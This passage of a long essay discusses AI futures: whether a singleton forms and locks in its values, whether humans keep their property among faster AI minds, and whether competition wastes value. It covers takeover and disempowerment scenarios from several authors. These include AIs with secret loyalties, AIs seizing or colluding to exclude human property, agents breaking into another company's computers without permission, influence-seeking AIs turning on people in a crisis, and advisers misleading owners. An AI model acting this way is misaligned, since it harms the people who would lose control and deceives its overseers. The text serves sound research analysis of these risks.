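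The peaceful routes need states to hand over power. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from countries that it finds are trying to build weapons, but it cannot force them to stop. Assadi argues that if global bodies could enforce their decisions directly, they would have become a world government. A federation might become one gradually, and it can be hard to tell when it has. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor doing it. Such a coalition could easily become the start of a federation.

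A singleton might also form gradually, without anyone deciding to create it. Hanson has argued that national elites are merging into one global elite, which might eventually act as a world government. Assadi gives the example of human cloning, which very different countries regulate in similar ways. He also warns against looking only at existing institutions. Someone in the year 600 wondering whether one state would ever control the whole Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires, and not foreseen the rise of Islam.

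Powers that see a singleton coming can join forces against it. But Hoffman notes that some may do so only because each hopes to become the singleton later, in which case their alliance merely postpones the problem.

### Keeping the same goals

Permanent rule can mean that the same institution stays in power, or that the same values go on guiding it. The physicist Jess Riedel's definition, which *What is lock in* reports, includes both. If an AI singleton has values that do not change over time, those values are locked in. With Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, Riedel wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people can.)

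Past emperors wanted to rule permanently and failed. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives several reasons. Rulers die, and much changes when they hand over power. New generations want different things from the old ones. No government can watch everything in its territory, and droughts and shortages upset the best plans. He thinks advanced technology could remove nearly all of these causes of change, especially in a society of digital people. Digital people need not age, they use few resources, and whoever controls the computer they run on can see and control everything about them.

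Assadi, who cites *AGI and Lock-in*, explains how such a society could keep its values. People today mostly pass on their values in writing, which loses information and leaves later readers to interpret it in their own way. An AI could preserve much more detail, because digital error correction can repair damaged copies exactly. It could also respond to physical threats to the computers that store those copies. If its goals drifted anyway, somebody could reset it to an earlier state.

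Error correction could preserve a government's founding goals for a very long time. Suppose a government keeps nine copies of those goals, compares them every day, and restores any copy that differs from the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted on a given day, independently of the others. The government can lose the original only if at least five copies fail on the same day. There are 126 ways to choose five copies out of nine, so the chance is about 126 × (1/1,000)^5, or 1 in 8 trillion. Over a billion years of daily checks, the chance of losing the original adds up to about 5%, and a few more copies would make it negligible.

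This works only if the copies fail independently. If a software flaw or a persuasive argument changed five or more copies in the same way, those copies would win the vote, and the checks would then spread the altered version to the rest.

Values can also drift without any change to the stored copy. An instruction to protect all people may be preserved perfectly without settling whether ems count as people. A government that stored a whole mind could ask it such questions, which is an advantage over a written constitution. But the stored mind may never have considered them, and its answers could depend on who asks and what they tell it first.

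A ruler also needs others to carry out its goals. Human rulers depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse orders, while a digital ruler could make copies of itself to do the monitoring and enforcement, as Karnofsky suggests. Hoffman assumes that agents with the same goals will coordinate well enough to count as one agent. This seems right if the goal is a state of the world, such as a galaxy full of libraries, but it is wrong if the goal is selfish, because two copies of a man who wants to be king would each want the throne for himself.

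The AIs that enforce a singleton's rule may also secretly serve someone else, which could bring the singleton down. *Here Are The Pathways* lists "secret loyalties", hidden objectives that someone has given an AI, among the ways a group could use AI to seize power and set up a totalitarian regime. Resetting the enforcers to an earlier state would not help if the loyalty had been there from the start.

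A ruler able to lock in its values might choose not to. MacAskill told Wiblin that we don't know enough about the best possible future, and that locking in today's guesses risks making their errors permanent. But Karnofsky argues that a society that stays open keeps getting new chances to lock itself in, and that even a few years under rulers who want lock-in could be enough to lock it in indefinitely. So rulers would have to keep choosing restraint, unless an open society found some way to prevent lock-in permanently.

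### Decay, distance and rivals

Hanson doubts that large coordinated systems keep working well for long. In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he describes how large software systems become rigid. Programmers add features and adapt the code to new hardware and customers, usually haphazardly, so parts that used to be separate come to depend on each other and each further change becomes harder. A thorough reorganisation helps for a while, but people nearly always end up throwing the system away and writing a new one.

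Hanson sees something similar in law, which grows more complicated and harder to change until somebody like the emperor Justinian simplifies it. Older firms grow more slowly, empires rise and fall, and industries with very few firms innovate much less than those with many. But whole biospheres and competitive industries seem to keep improving while their members decay and die. Hanson asks which of these a world government would resemble, and leaves the question open.

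Exact copying can preserve a government's goals but not its ability to achieve them. This kind of decay comes from changes in the government's surroundings, and restoring its old code doesn't reverse those changes. The decay might slow if there were less to adapt to. Assadi considers the possibility that technological progress eventually stops, and a singleton that had already discovered everything useful might have few reasons to modify itself.

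But decay may not end a singleton's rule. Rotten software disappears because somebody writes a replacement, and a declining firm loses its customers to a better one. A singleton has no competitors, so it might become slow and incompetent and still stay in power. Hanson's examples are therefore better evidence that a singleton would stagnate than that it would collapse. The fall of empires is better evidence for collapse, although many empires had foreign enemies, which a singleton would not.

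Hanson's work on culture implies that the stagnation could be worse. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that weak government may be a big reason societies have had to compete, which kept their cultures well adapted. Stronger government could let a culture drift further into dysfunction before anything corrects it. In another post, Hanson warns that without new ways to make cultures adapt, civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely. If he is right, control by one system and a world shared by many would keep recurring, and neither would be permanent.

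Distance is a different sort of problem for a single ruler. *Nautilus* compares a cosmic government with a police force that takes three weeks to answer a report of a robbery, and asks what would be the point of living under it. The real delays would be far longer, because the nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light-years away. A government on Earth would hear about a revolt there more than four years late, and its response would take at least four more years to arrive. A one-way message across the galaxy would take up to about 100,000 years.

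Central command cannot work at such distances, but a singleton might not need it. If all settlements share the same unselfish goals and have enough loyal enforcers, each can suppress a revolt without outside orders, and together they would still be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. But each settlement would also have to correct its own errors. One whose values have drifted may have thousands of years to arm itself before anybody far away finds out.

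Finally, a singleton on Earth may meet a civilisation that started elsewhere. Assadi, crediting Finnveden, observes that the problem of many competing powers recurs whenever two such civilisations meet. Karnofsky notes that there are no signs of intelligent life beyond Earth, so this may be a very distant worry, or none at all.

### How much of the future would one ruler get?

A simple model helps to show how much depends on permanence. Let the world have two states, many powers and one. In each century, a multipolar world has a chance s of becoming a singleton, and a singleton has a chance b of breaking up. Over a very long time, the two kinds of change have to balance. If the share of time under a singleton is p, then

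(1 − p) × s = p × b, and so p = s/(s + b).

Suppose that in each century a multipolar world has a 1% chance of becoming a singleton (s), and a singleton has a 0.1% chance of breaking down (b). Multipolar periods then last 10,000 years on average and singletons 100,000, so a singleton rules 91% of the time in the long run. If both chances are 1%, the future is split evenly between the two. The singleton's share reaches 100% only if b is exactly zero.

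The next table starts from a multipolar world and gives the chance that a singleton is in charge at later dates.

| Chances per century | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s = 1%, b = 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| s = 1%, b = 0.1% | 10% | 61% | 91% |
| s = 1%, b = 0 | 10% | 63% | 100% |

These chances are only illustrative, but the first column shows that for the first thousand years nearly everything depends on s, and permanence hardly matters. Permanence could start to matter much sooner, though, if history speeds up. Karnofsky points out that if digital people run much faster than humans, a great deal of history could fit into this century. If political change sped up a hundredfold with them, the 10,000-year column would describe the world one century after the speed-up.

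In the model so far, a multipolar world always survives until it becomes a singleton. Suppose instead that each century it has a chance s of becoming a singleton and a chance x of going extinct. The chance that the singleton comes first is then s/(s + x), which is 91% if x is a tenth of s and 50% if they are equal. Break-ups make extinction more likely, because each one returns the world to a multipolar state in which it could go extinct. If b and x both stay constant and above zero, extinction is certain in the end, even if singletons never die out.

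Many powers could also become permanent without merging. Karnofsky gives three reasons why military competition between societies might end. The first is that whoever first develops the technology gains an overwhelming lead, which points to a singleton. The second is that the major powers divide up the galaxy by an enforceable agreement, which might itself count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition if it were strong enough to bind everybody. The third is that space settlements are much easier to defend than to attack, and a world of impregnable settlements would not be a singleton. If m is the chance per century of locking in such a world, the chance that a singleton comes first falls to s/(s + x + m). With s at 1% and the other two at 0.5% each, it is 50%.

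"Given enough time" also assumes that s does not shrink toward zero. Suppose it starts at 10% per century and halves every century, perhaps because settlements spread out and become harder to conquer. Then the chance that a singleton ever forms is only about 19%, however long the world lasts, and most of that chance comes from the first few centuries.

By the same arithmetic, permanent rule is easier to achieve than the constant-rate model suggests if the chance of breakup falls over time. If a new singleton has a 10% chance of breaking up in its first century, and that chance halves every century afterward, it has about an 81% chance of never breaking up. MacAskill describes history as having "early plasticity, later rigidity", like molten glass that anyone can shape until it cools. If he is right, the chance of breakup would fall in roughly this way. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the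 Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical review of his book, calls MacAskill's claim contentious.

The historical evidence gives little support for a falling b. Hanson cites a study by Daepp and colleagues in which a firm's chance of dying did not seem to depend on its age, which would correspond to a constant b. He also cites Scheffer and colleagues, who found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. Those states had mortal rulers and imperfect records, so they may be a poor guide to a digital government. But without support from past governments, the case for a falling b has to rest on the new technology.

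So Bostrom's hypothesis that a singleton will eventually form is true only if s stays high enough for long enough, and the multipolar world neither dies out nor becomes permanent first. A singleton would rule most of the long run only if break-ups were also rare compared with mergers, and its rule would be literally permanent only if the risk of a break-up fell quickly towards zero. Exact copying could do a lot to reduce that risk, but only if the singleton also avoids failures that affect all the copies at once and keeps its enforcers loyal wherever they are.

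## Would humans keep a place in an economy of many faster minds?

If no singleton ever forms, and AIs and ems with many different owners and goals keep trading with one another, nobody will rule over humans, but humans will still need a way to live. Hanson expected them to manage. In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson (2008) wrote that most conflicts in our society take place within systems of peace and property, and that the winners seldom do others much harm by spending what they gain. Yudkowsky thought that humans could lose nearly everything even in a shared takeoff, because they would be unable to take part in it.

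### Why the gains would not reach people

A few days after Hanson's post, Yudkowsky accepted most of Hanson's picture for the sake of argument. He imagined AIs that sell each other so many insights and pieces of code that none can take off alone. An AI can install a better algorithm by changing its own code, but a human brain can't, and its neurons fire at most a hundred or two hundred times a second, whatever anyone discovers. Yudkowsky thought that even ems would struggle, since an em is a copy of a brain that nobody documented or designed for upgrades.

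In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky compared humans in this economy to a country, such as North Korea, that cannot adopt new technology and in which nobody can invest. Somebody could sneak past the border guards and open a shop there, but the money would earn more elsewhere, so only a person who cared about North Koreans would do it. He expected AIs to invest in one another for the same reason, except for any that valued human welfare for its own sake. In a shared takeoff, even a few such AIs would make things somewhat better for people.

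### What comparative advantage leaves out

Economists often answer such fears with the law of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. It shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Working alone, Freedonia spends 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes all 60 buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia spends 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

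The example assumes that trading takes no effort. In 2008 Yudkowsky pointed out that an employer has to train a worker, supervise the work and check the results. He blamed unemployment on burdens like these, along with taxes, regulation and a lack of trust. A large difference in speed would make the problem much worse. If an AI thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person, it waits nearly fourteen months of its own time for an answer that takes the person an hour, and it still has to check the answer.

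Suppose a day of a person's work is worth $50 to a firm run by AIs, but the firm has to spend $20 of computing time explaining the task, $10 monitoring the work and $30 checking it. These costs total $60, so the firm would lose $10 a day even if the person worked for nothing. If v is the value of the work and c is the total cost of explaining, monitoring and checking it, the highest wage the firm can pay without losing money is v − c, which is −$10 here.

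Better tools might cut the cost to $45. The firm could then pay up to $5 a day and both sides would gain from the trade, as Ricardo's law implies. But a person who needs $15 a day for food and shelter cannot live on $5. People can live on their wages only if v − c is at least their cost of living.

Yudkowsky stressed this second failure in 2024. Ricardo's arithmetic rests on the assumption that every worker goes on existing, but after cars arrived, it wasn't always profitable to buy a horse enough hay to live on. The cost of living can also rise, because people need land and sunlight that AIs could use for something else. European colonists did not always gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, because the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more than the land.

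How far the argument holds depends on how completely AIs can replace people. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* thinks Ricardo's law still applies while AIs are narrow tools, but not once an AI can do whole jobs for much less than any human wage. Under *AGI will not make labor worthless*, another commenter calls perfect substitution "a very big if", since an AI may beat people at a narrowly defined job without replacing everything they do. In chess, for example, computers have been better than every human player for about twenty years, yet people still pay to watch grandmasters. But this demand comes from humans, who can keep paying only if they have income from something other than jobs that AIs have taken over.

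### Living on capital

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson compares humans in a world of vastly more capable robots to retirees choosing a foreign country to live in. Someone who has to work wants a country that values his skills, but a retiree cares less about that and more about low prices and protection from theft. Hanson argues that humans will likewise have few skills to offer, but if the robots respect their property, their "retirement income" should buy a comfortable place from which to watch.

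The income goes only to people who own assets. *On comparative advantage and AGI* asks how people without capital would survive if AIs outcompeted their labour, and Hanson's argument doesn't directly answer that question. Humanity could be rich as a whole while most people depended on relatives, charity or a government that taxed the owners.

For the owners, a falling share of the economy can go together with enormous wealth. Suppose investments grow as fast as the economy, and humans spend a tenth of their returns and reinvest the rest. Their holdings then grow at 90% of the economy's rate. When the economy has doubled n times, human wealth has grown by a factor of 2^(0.9n), so humanity's share is

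2^(0.9n) / 2^n = 2^(−0.1n)

of what it was at the start. It falls by half after 10 doublings and to about 0.1% after 100. Meanwhile, absolute human wealth has grown 2^90 times, or about a billion billion billion.

| Human holdings grow at | Share left after 10 doublings | Share left after 100 doublings | Growth in absolute wealth after 100 doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% of the economy's rate | 93% | 50% | 2^99 times |
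| 90% of the economy's rate | 50% | 0.1% | 2^90 times |
| 50% of the economy's rate | 3% | less than a trillionth of 1% | 2^50 times |

At the growth rate of 2008, a hundred doublings of the economy would take about 1,600 years. If the economy doubled every week to every month, as Hanson expected after ems arrive, a hundred doublings would take between two and eight years.

These figures measure growth in wealth, not in land or energy. If energy use rose in step with output, after about 44 doublings the economy would need all the energy the Sun gives off. Later growth would have to come from other stars or from getting more value out of the same energy. Goods that the economy learns to make cheaply would become nearly free, but the price of a hectare of farmland might rise as fast as the economy grows. In that case, a family with 2^90 times its original fortune could buy only a thousandth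 as much farmland as before. The family could be in trouble if it rents, but not if it already owns the land it needs and can keep it.

AIs could ruin people without seizing their property. A commenter on Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2*, a post about the philosopher David Chalmers's work on superintelligence, imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. Nobody owns the oxygen, so ten billion humans would have no property right to invoke against them. The commenter added that hyperinflation could wipe out all inherited wealth.

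Whether humans keep a place therefore depends on whether AIs respect human property and whether the law protects what people need. Even a small risk of confiscation each time the economy doubles would add up quickly if the economy grew fast. If AIs had a 1% chance of confiscating human wealth during each doubling, the chance that humans still had it after 100 doublings would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.

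### Why AIs might respect human property

Hanson is optimistic because he expects AIs to own property too and to want protection from one another. If the same courts and contracts also protect humans, an AI that attacks human property undermines the legal system it relies on. Hanson therefore thought people should worry less about giving AIs the right values and more about having the same laws for humans and AIs.

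In his reply to Chalmers, Hanson relied mainly on retirement and bequest contracts, which older generations would use to save for later years and to pay younger generations to stay loyal to what their elders cared about. If courts enforced these contracts widely and consistently, the practice would become entrenched. Later generations would then hesitate to break it, because making some contracts worthless would lead people to doubt the others, and larger social arrangements depend on them. Hanson conceded that this might not work in every scenario, but he thought it much easier and safer to attempt than Chalmers's ideal of proving that an AI and all its successors would always keep certain benign values.

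Guive Assadi similarly argues in *The case for AI property rights* that an AI with savings and trading partners would put them at risk by rebelling, while an AI without legal standing would have nothing to lose. The risk of losing them could restrain even an AI that wants only paperclips, since it could work, invest and spend its income on paperclips. Assadi accepts that such an AI might still prefer to own everything, and that no bargain would be possible with an AI that had certain goals.

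A rough calculation shows when the threat to their own institutions would be enough to stop AIs from seizing human wealth. Suppose humans own a share s of all wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs seize the human share, their own property system has a chance q of breaking down, which would destroy a fraction L of all wealth. They can expect to hold 1 − qL if they seize it and 1 − s if they don't, so seizure pays only if s is greater than qL. If a breakdown would destroy a fifth of all wealth, AIs gain from seizing a human share of one half even when a breakdown is certain. But if humans own only 0.1%, seizure would leave the AIs worse off on average whenever the chance of a breakdown is above 0.5%.

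So the shrinking human share in the wealth example has an advantage, because it makes humans less worth robbing. By this reasoning, human property is in most danger early on, when it is a large share of all wealth. But humans would also be better able to defend it then, because AIs would still depend on them for power stations, chip factories and much else.

The same formula helps assess a well-known argument of Yudkowsky's. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, and some people expect superintelligences to leave humans that small share. Yudkowsky replied that the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, would not give a stranger $77 merely because it was the same tiny fraction of his wealth. He is right that a sacrifice is not worth making just because it is small. But Hanson gives a reason to make it, and even a weak reason could be enough when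 there is so little to gain. A one-in-a-hundred-million chance of destroying a fifth of all wealth would outweigh the extra sunlight. Hanson's argument works only if q is real and AIs cannot reduce it to practically nothing by making an exception for humans.

Carl Shulman raised a different problem during the 2008 debate. He argued that humans could keep their capital only if ems were obedient and controllable enough, but that anyone who could control ems that well could also use them to set up a global singleton. This problem is serious for a plan that relies on obedience. Hanson relied mainly on the ems' own interest in stable law, which would leave them free to refuse a would-be conqueror, but also to turn on their creators if their interests changed.

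AIs also don't have this interest yet, because they own nothing. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game-theoretic models to argue that current law is likely to trap humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though both would lose a great deal in the conflict. They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, much as corporations can. If they are right, economic growth alone would not produce the protection Hanson describes, and someone would have to give AIs these rights before the legal system could restrain them.

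Even if the law held, humans might get less than they would from AIs that cared about them. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* makes this point in reply to Hanson, comparing what a person gains from trading with the world economy with what they would gain if the economy's main goal were to please them. This is a good argument for preferring AIs that care about people, but it doesn't count against law as a second-best option for people who cannot be sure of building such AIs.

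### Could AIs agree to leave humans out?

Yudkowsky thought AIs could easily keep property rights among themselves and drop them for humans. They would only have to agree on whom to exclude, and the line between humans and AIs is about as clear as any could be. He also thought AIs would have better ways to reach agreements than people do. In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he suggested that computer-based minds would coordinate best by knowing each other's source code or by openly adopting precise decision rules. Humans can't offer anything like that, so AIs that deal with one another on these terms might leave humans out because they can't check a human promise, even if they have no plan to rob anyone.

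Some historical cases support Yudkowsky. Henry VIII seized the land of England's monasteries in the 1530s, and English property law did not collapse. Many landowners bought the land from the Crown. The United States took vast territory from Native Americans while its courts kept enforcing contracts among the settlers. In each case the victims were an easily recognised group, and most other owners had little reason to think they would be next.

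Hanson has to reply that AIs would have such a reason. He recommended making the division between humans and AIs less prominent than other divisions, and there would be many others, since AIs would differ in design, owner, age and goals. Age may matter most. Each generation of AIs will soon be out of date, and will then hold savings that its successors could take. An AI that helps to rob the generation before it sets a precedent for its successors to rob it too. Similarly, workers today support pensions partly because they expect to grow old.

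The weak point is that no AI expects to become human. AIs could adopt a rule that protects only obsolete machines, and it would give them at least as much security. Hanson's case is stronger if human and AI property are so mixed together in the same companies and funds that nobody can take one without damaging the other. He also expected ems to come first, though the AIs that companies have built so far are not copies of anyone. If ems did come first, his case would be stronger because many of the richest minds would remember being human and might have living relatives.

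AIs might also organise themselves without any human court or contract. Suppose that hundreds of agents at one company coordinated without permission to break into another company's computers. That would weaken Hanson's premise in one respect, by showing that AIs can work together on a large scale without human institutions. It would be much weaker evidence that AIs could rob humans and stay at peace afterwards. Agents run by the same company would have no property to protect from each other. AIs with different owners would have to divide what they took and then trust one another not to steal again, which is harder than joining an attack.

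### Losing influence without a seizure of power

In every scenario so far, someone decides to take what belongs to humans. Several writers think humans could also lose control while their property rights remain formally intact.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave two such stories in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In the first, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, but what they want is often hard to measure. Police forces reduce reported crime instead of actual crime, and companies increase profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies but have less and less control over what happens, while their advisers persuade them otherwise. If Christiano is right, a fortune that has grown 2^90 times could give its owner little real power.

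In Christiano's second story, some AIs acquire a drive for influence because behaviour that wins influence also scores well in training. They cooperate for as long as that works best for them. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster strains the system, and many automated systems fail or turn on people at about the same time. This can happen without a plan, because each AI may see that its chances are better now that the others are failing too.

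Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, coined the term "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) for a scenario in which companies automate their management and the ones that automate most outcompete the rest. These companies trade increasingly with one another, at a speed and complexity that human directors cannot follow. Production grows, and for a long time people get richer. But the companies also use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive. Shutting down one company does not help, because its competitors take over its business. Critch therefore sees the danger in the process that links the companies, and doubts that making each AI do what its own company wants would remove it.

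A shareholder in Critch's story has strong reason to object before the water runs out, and with a trustworthy AI adviser he would know what was happening. So the story needs some further explanation of why shareholders don't prevent this, such as advisers who mislead their clients, or competition so severe that an owner who slows down loses everything to one who doesn't.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even a gradual increase in AI abilities, with no coordinated attempt to gain power, poses a substantial risk that humans will end up powerless. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As machines get better at these roles, institutions can neglect people and still function.

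In the economy, AIs replace workers first and decision-makers later. In the state, a government staffed by AIs and funded by taxes on AI companies may work very efficiently while elections matter less and less, much as oil-rich governments can ignore their citizens. In culture, AIs produce more and more of what people read and watch, and offer companionship. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticizes parts of the paper but credits its point that, until now, a culture could last only if it kept people alive and economically productive. When the economy no longer needs people, ideas that are bad for them can spread without that check.

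Changes in one area also make the others worse. Companies that employ few people have more money to spend on influencing governments, a government that needs its citizens less has less reason to resist, and AI-made content may make all this seem normal. This is a problem for Hanson because a legislature can change the law that protects human property. A tax, inflation or a new rule about the atmosphere could take most of what humans have without invalidating any contract.

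An early commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* agreed that society serves people partly because it relies on their labour and thought, but thought power was more likely to end up with a small group of humans, or with plainly misaligned AIs, than to slip away from all humans at once. The commenter argued that if developers can stop their AIs from lying outrageously or tampering with measurements, shareholders, directors and governments will be able to see what is going on and will want to keep control. Ordinary people might still fare very badly, but whether the result was an existential catastrophe would depend on what the few who kept power did with it.

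Other critics say that people can own a slice of the whole economy through index funds, and that states can tax AI companies and pay out the proceeds. Both would help, but an index fund cannot hold a company that never sells shares to the public, and tax revenue reaches citizens only if the government still has some reason to pay them.

Defenders of the thesis also point to the cost of staying in charge. Imagine two rival teams of humans and AIs, and suppose that whichever has more power at the end of each week survives. The people in one team tell their AIs to do whatever makes the team strongest. The other team's members insist on understanding and approving each decision, which takes time, so they lose. Every AI in this example obeys its owners. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* likewise treats disempowerment as the baseline even if developers learn to align AIs with their users,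 because people will keep handing over power voluntarily. The example assumes that rivals face a fight to the death every week, and the case for giving up control is a good deal weaker when they don't. (What sustained competition does to values over the long run is a separate matter.)

The most thorough published criticism is *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) by Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. He argues that gradual scenarios treat technology as the driving force and people as bystanders. He says that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and that Atoosa Kasirzadeh does the same in a scenario where manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms build up until society collapses. Nobody puts up meaningful opposition in either scenario. Jedlička thinks a society losing its jobs and its say in government would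 notice and fight back, so the trend might reverse, split or break off suddenly.

Jedlička is surely right that there would be conflict. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so a widespread belief that AI will make them powerless could start a political movement long before it came true. But such a movement would not necessarily win. In his main historical example, military technology, the social response made the technology advance faster, because the success of the atomic bomb led governments to spend far more on weapons research.

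Timing also matters. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and a tax revolt works because a government needs the money. If AIs replace people slowly and visibly, workers and voters have years in which they can still demand a lasting claim on the wealth AIs produce. If they wait until machines do nearly all the work, they will have little labor or tax money to withhold.

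## Would competition among many use up what makes the future valuable?

The future could still go badly even if humans keep their property, or if the AIs and ems that replace them live lives as rich as ours. If independent powers compete for long enough, those that spend anything on art, friendship or rest may lose ground to those that put everything into growth, until only the latter remain. This could happen even if nobody conquered anyone or wanted this outcome.

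Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes it in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His example is farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved, died or took up farming. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, although early farmers were sicker and worse fed than the people they displaced. Nobody chose this for humanity, because nobody in the Stone Age could coordinate the whole world.

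People today seem freer than that. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks makes them somewhat less competitive. But he gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. First, incomes are now far above subsistence, but population growth may eventually push them back down if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth. Second, technology now changes too quickly for any set of institutions to drive out the others before conditions change again. If technology ever stops improving, the most competitive institutions will have time to do so.

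### A race for the stars

The best-known model of such a future is in Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He wanted to know whether a wave of alien colonists could have passed through our part of the galaxy without leaving obvious traces, but noted that the model might also describe our descendants. In the model, space is nearly empty apart from scattered "oases" such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds towards oases further out. Many seeds fail on the way or hit dust grains and cosmic rays.

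Hanson assumed that nobody owns an oasis until a seed lands there, and that whoever lands first keeps it. He thought property rights would be especially hard to enforce against travellers moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also assumed that technology has stopped improving, that colonists have varied values and act independently, and that the race has gone on long enough for the fastest strategies to take over the frontier.

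Let R be the resources a colony has available for launching seeds, C the cost of each seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. The expected number of survivors is

G = R / (C × A).

Hanson showed that G, the average number of surviving offspring per colony, must equal 1 at the frontier. If frontier colonies had two surviving offspring each, some of them could launch a little earlier, or send their seeds a little further, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until colonists have turned all their surplus into speed. At that point, a colony that launches a thousand seeds loses 999 of them on average.

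The model also gives the speed of the whole wave, w:

1/w = 1/v + m/g,

where v is the speed of a seed, m is the rate at which seeds die per light-year and g is the rate at which a colony's resources are growing when it launches. Suppose that seeds fly at half the speed of light, that 2% of them die per light-year and that resources grow by 1% a year. Then 1/w = 2 + 2, so the wave moves at a quarter of the speed of light. Colonists who spend a hundredth of their growth on things they enjoy have g = 0.99% and move about 0.5% more slowly. After a million years they are some 1,250 light-years behind, and somebody else gets to each new oasis first.

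Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up rather than settle down, if they keep their ancestors' preferences. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling but leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. The colonists use only what supports rapid growth, so even in Hanson's model the race leaves a great deal unused, possibly including most starlight and most of the mass of stars.

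Hanson wrote that slower waves of colonists, with quite different preferences, could follow the first wave and live on what it left behind. A wave moving at 79% of the first one's speed would still reach about half as much space, since volume grows with the cube of speed and 0.79³ is about 0.49. He called these slower waves perhaps the most serious omission from his analysis.

Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, described life near the edge of such a wave a million years from now. He estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants, and he offered the scenario partly as a baseline for comparing others. He also explained that coordination could still prevent it while the economy near Earth is growing fast, because people there can send richer and more advanced forces to overrun anybody who leaves early. Once that growth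 slows, fast colonists who are far enough away are beyond their reach, and the race can no longer be stopped.

The race also needs many generations to have its effect. Hanson's seeds make short hops, and he assumed that no seed could reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage. *Space races* contrasts this with a model of long-range colonisation with only a few generations, where competition within a civilisation might lead to different strategies.

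### What selection would remove

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) applies a similar argument to minds. In one of his scenarios, uploads learn to separate their mental abilities into modules and to buy whichever module does a job best. Standard modules work together more easily than idiosyncratic ones, so competition favours minds that replace more and more of their own parts with standard ones. The result may be a technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In his other main scenario, minds stay conscious but give up humour, love, games, art and everything else that people enjoy for its own sake, because constant dull work pays better.

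These pleasures helped our ancestors survive and have children, but they may not stay useful. Bostrom argued that many of them may have evolved as displays, which show others that a person is healthy or talented enough to perform them. If future minds can check each other's abilities directly, the effort spent on such displays would be wasted.

Even a small handicap matters if it compounds. Suppose a lineage diverts 1% of its growth in every generation to what it values, so that each generation is 1% smaller than it would otherwise have been. After n generations, it will be 0.99^n times the size of a rival that started equal and diverted nothing. After 1,000 generations, that is about 0.004%.

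| Cost per generation | Relative size after 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically nothing |

The table shows how much the loss depends on the number of generations. A civilisation that settles its part of the universe in ten long jumps could devote 1% of its resources to pleasure throughout and lose only a tenth of its relative size.

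The example also assumes that nothing the lineage values helps it grow, but some of it probably would. Curiosity produces inventions, and business partners who are friends may need fewer lawyers. But this protects valuable activities only up to the point where more of them would slow growth, and there is no reason to think that the amount of friendship that maximizes growth is the amount anyone would want.

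### Paying for defence

In his 2008 reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky added that if many agents can each physically attack any other, they will spend huge amounts of "negentropy" (roughly, the capacity to do useful work) on defence and deterrence. He pictured agents seizing resources and defending them so that they could send out seeds to seize more, wasting most of a universe that could have been full of happy, safe people.

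A textbook model of contests shows how bad this could get. Suppose n equal rivals fight over resources worth V, and each wins a share equal to its share of total military spending, E. A rival that spends e ends up with

V × e/E − e,

and it gains by spending more until V(E − e)/E² = 1. When all n rivals spend the same amount, this gives

E = V(n − 1)/n.

Two rivals therefore waste half of what they are fighting over, and ten waste 90%.

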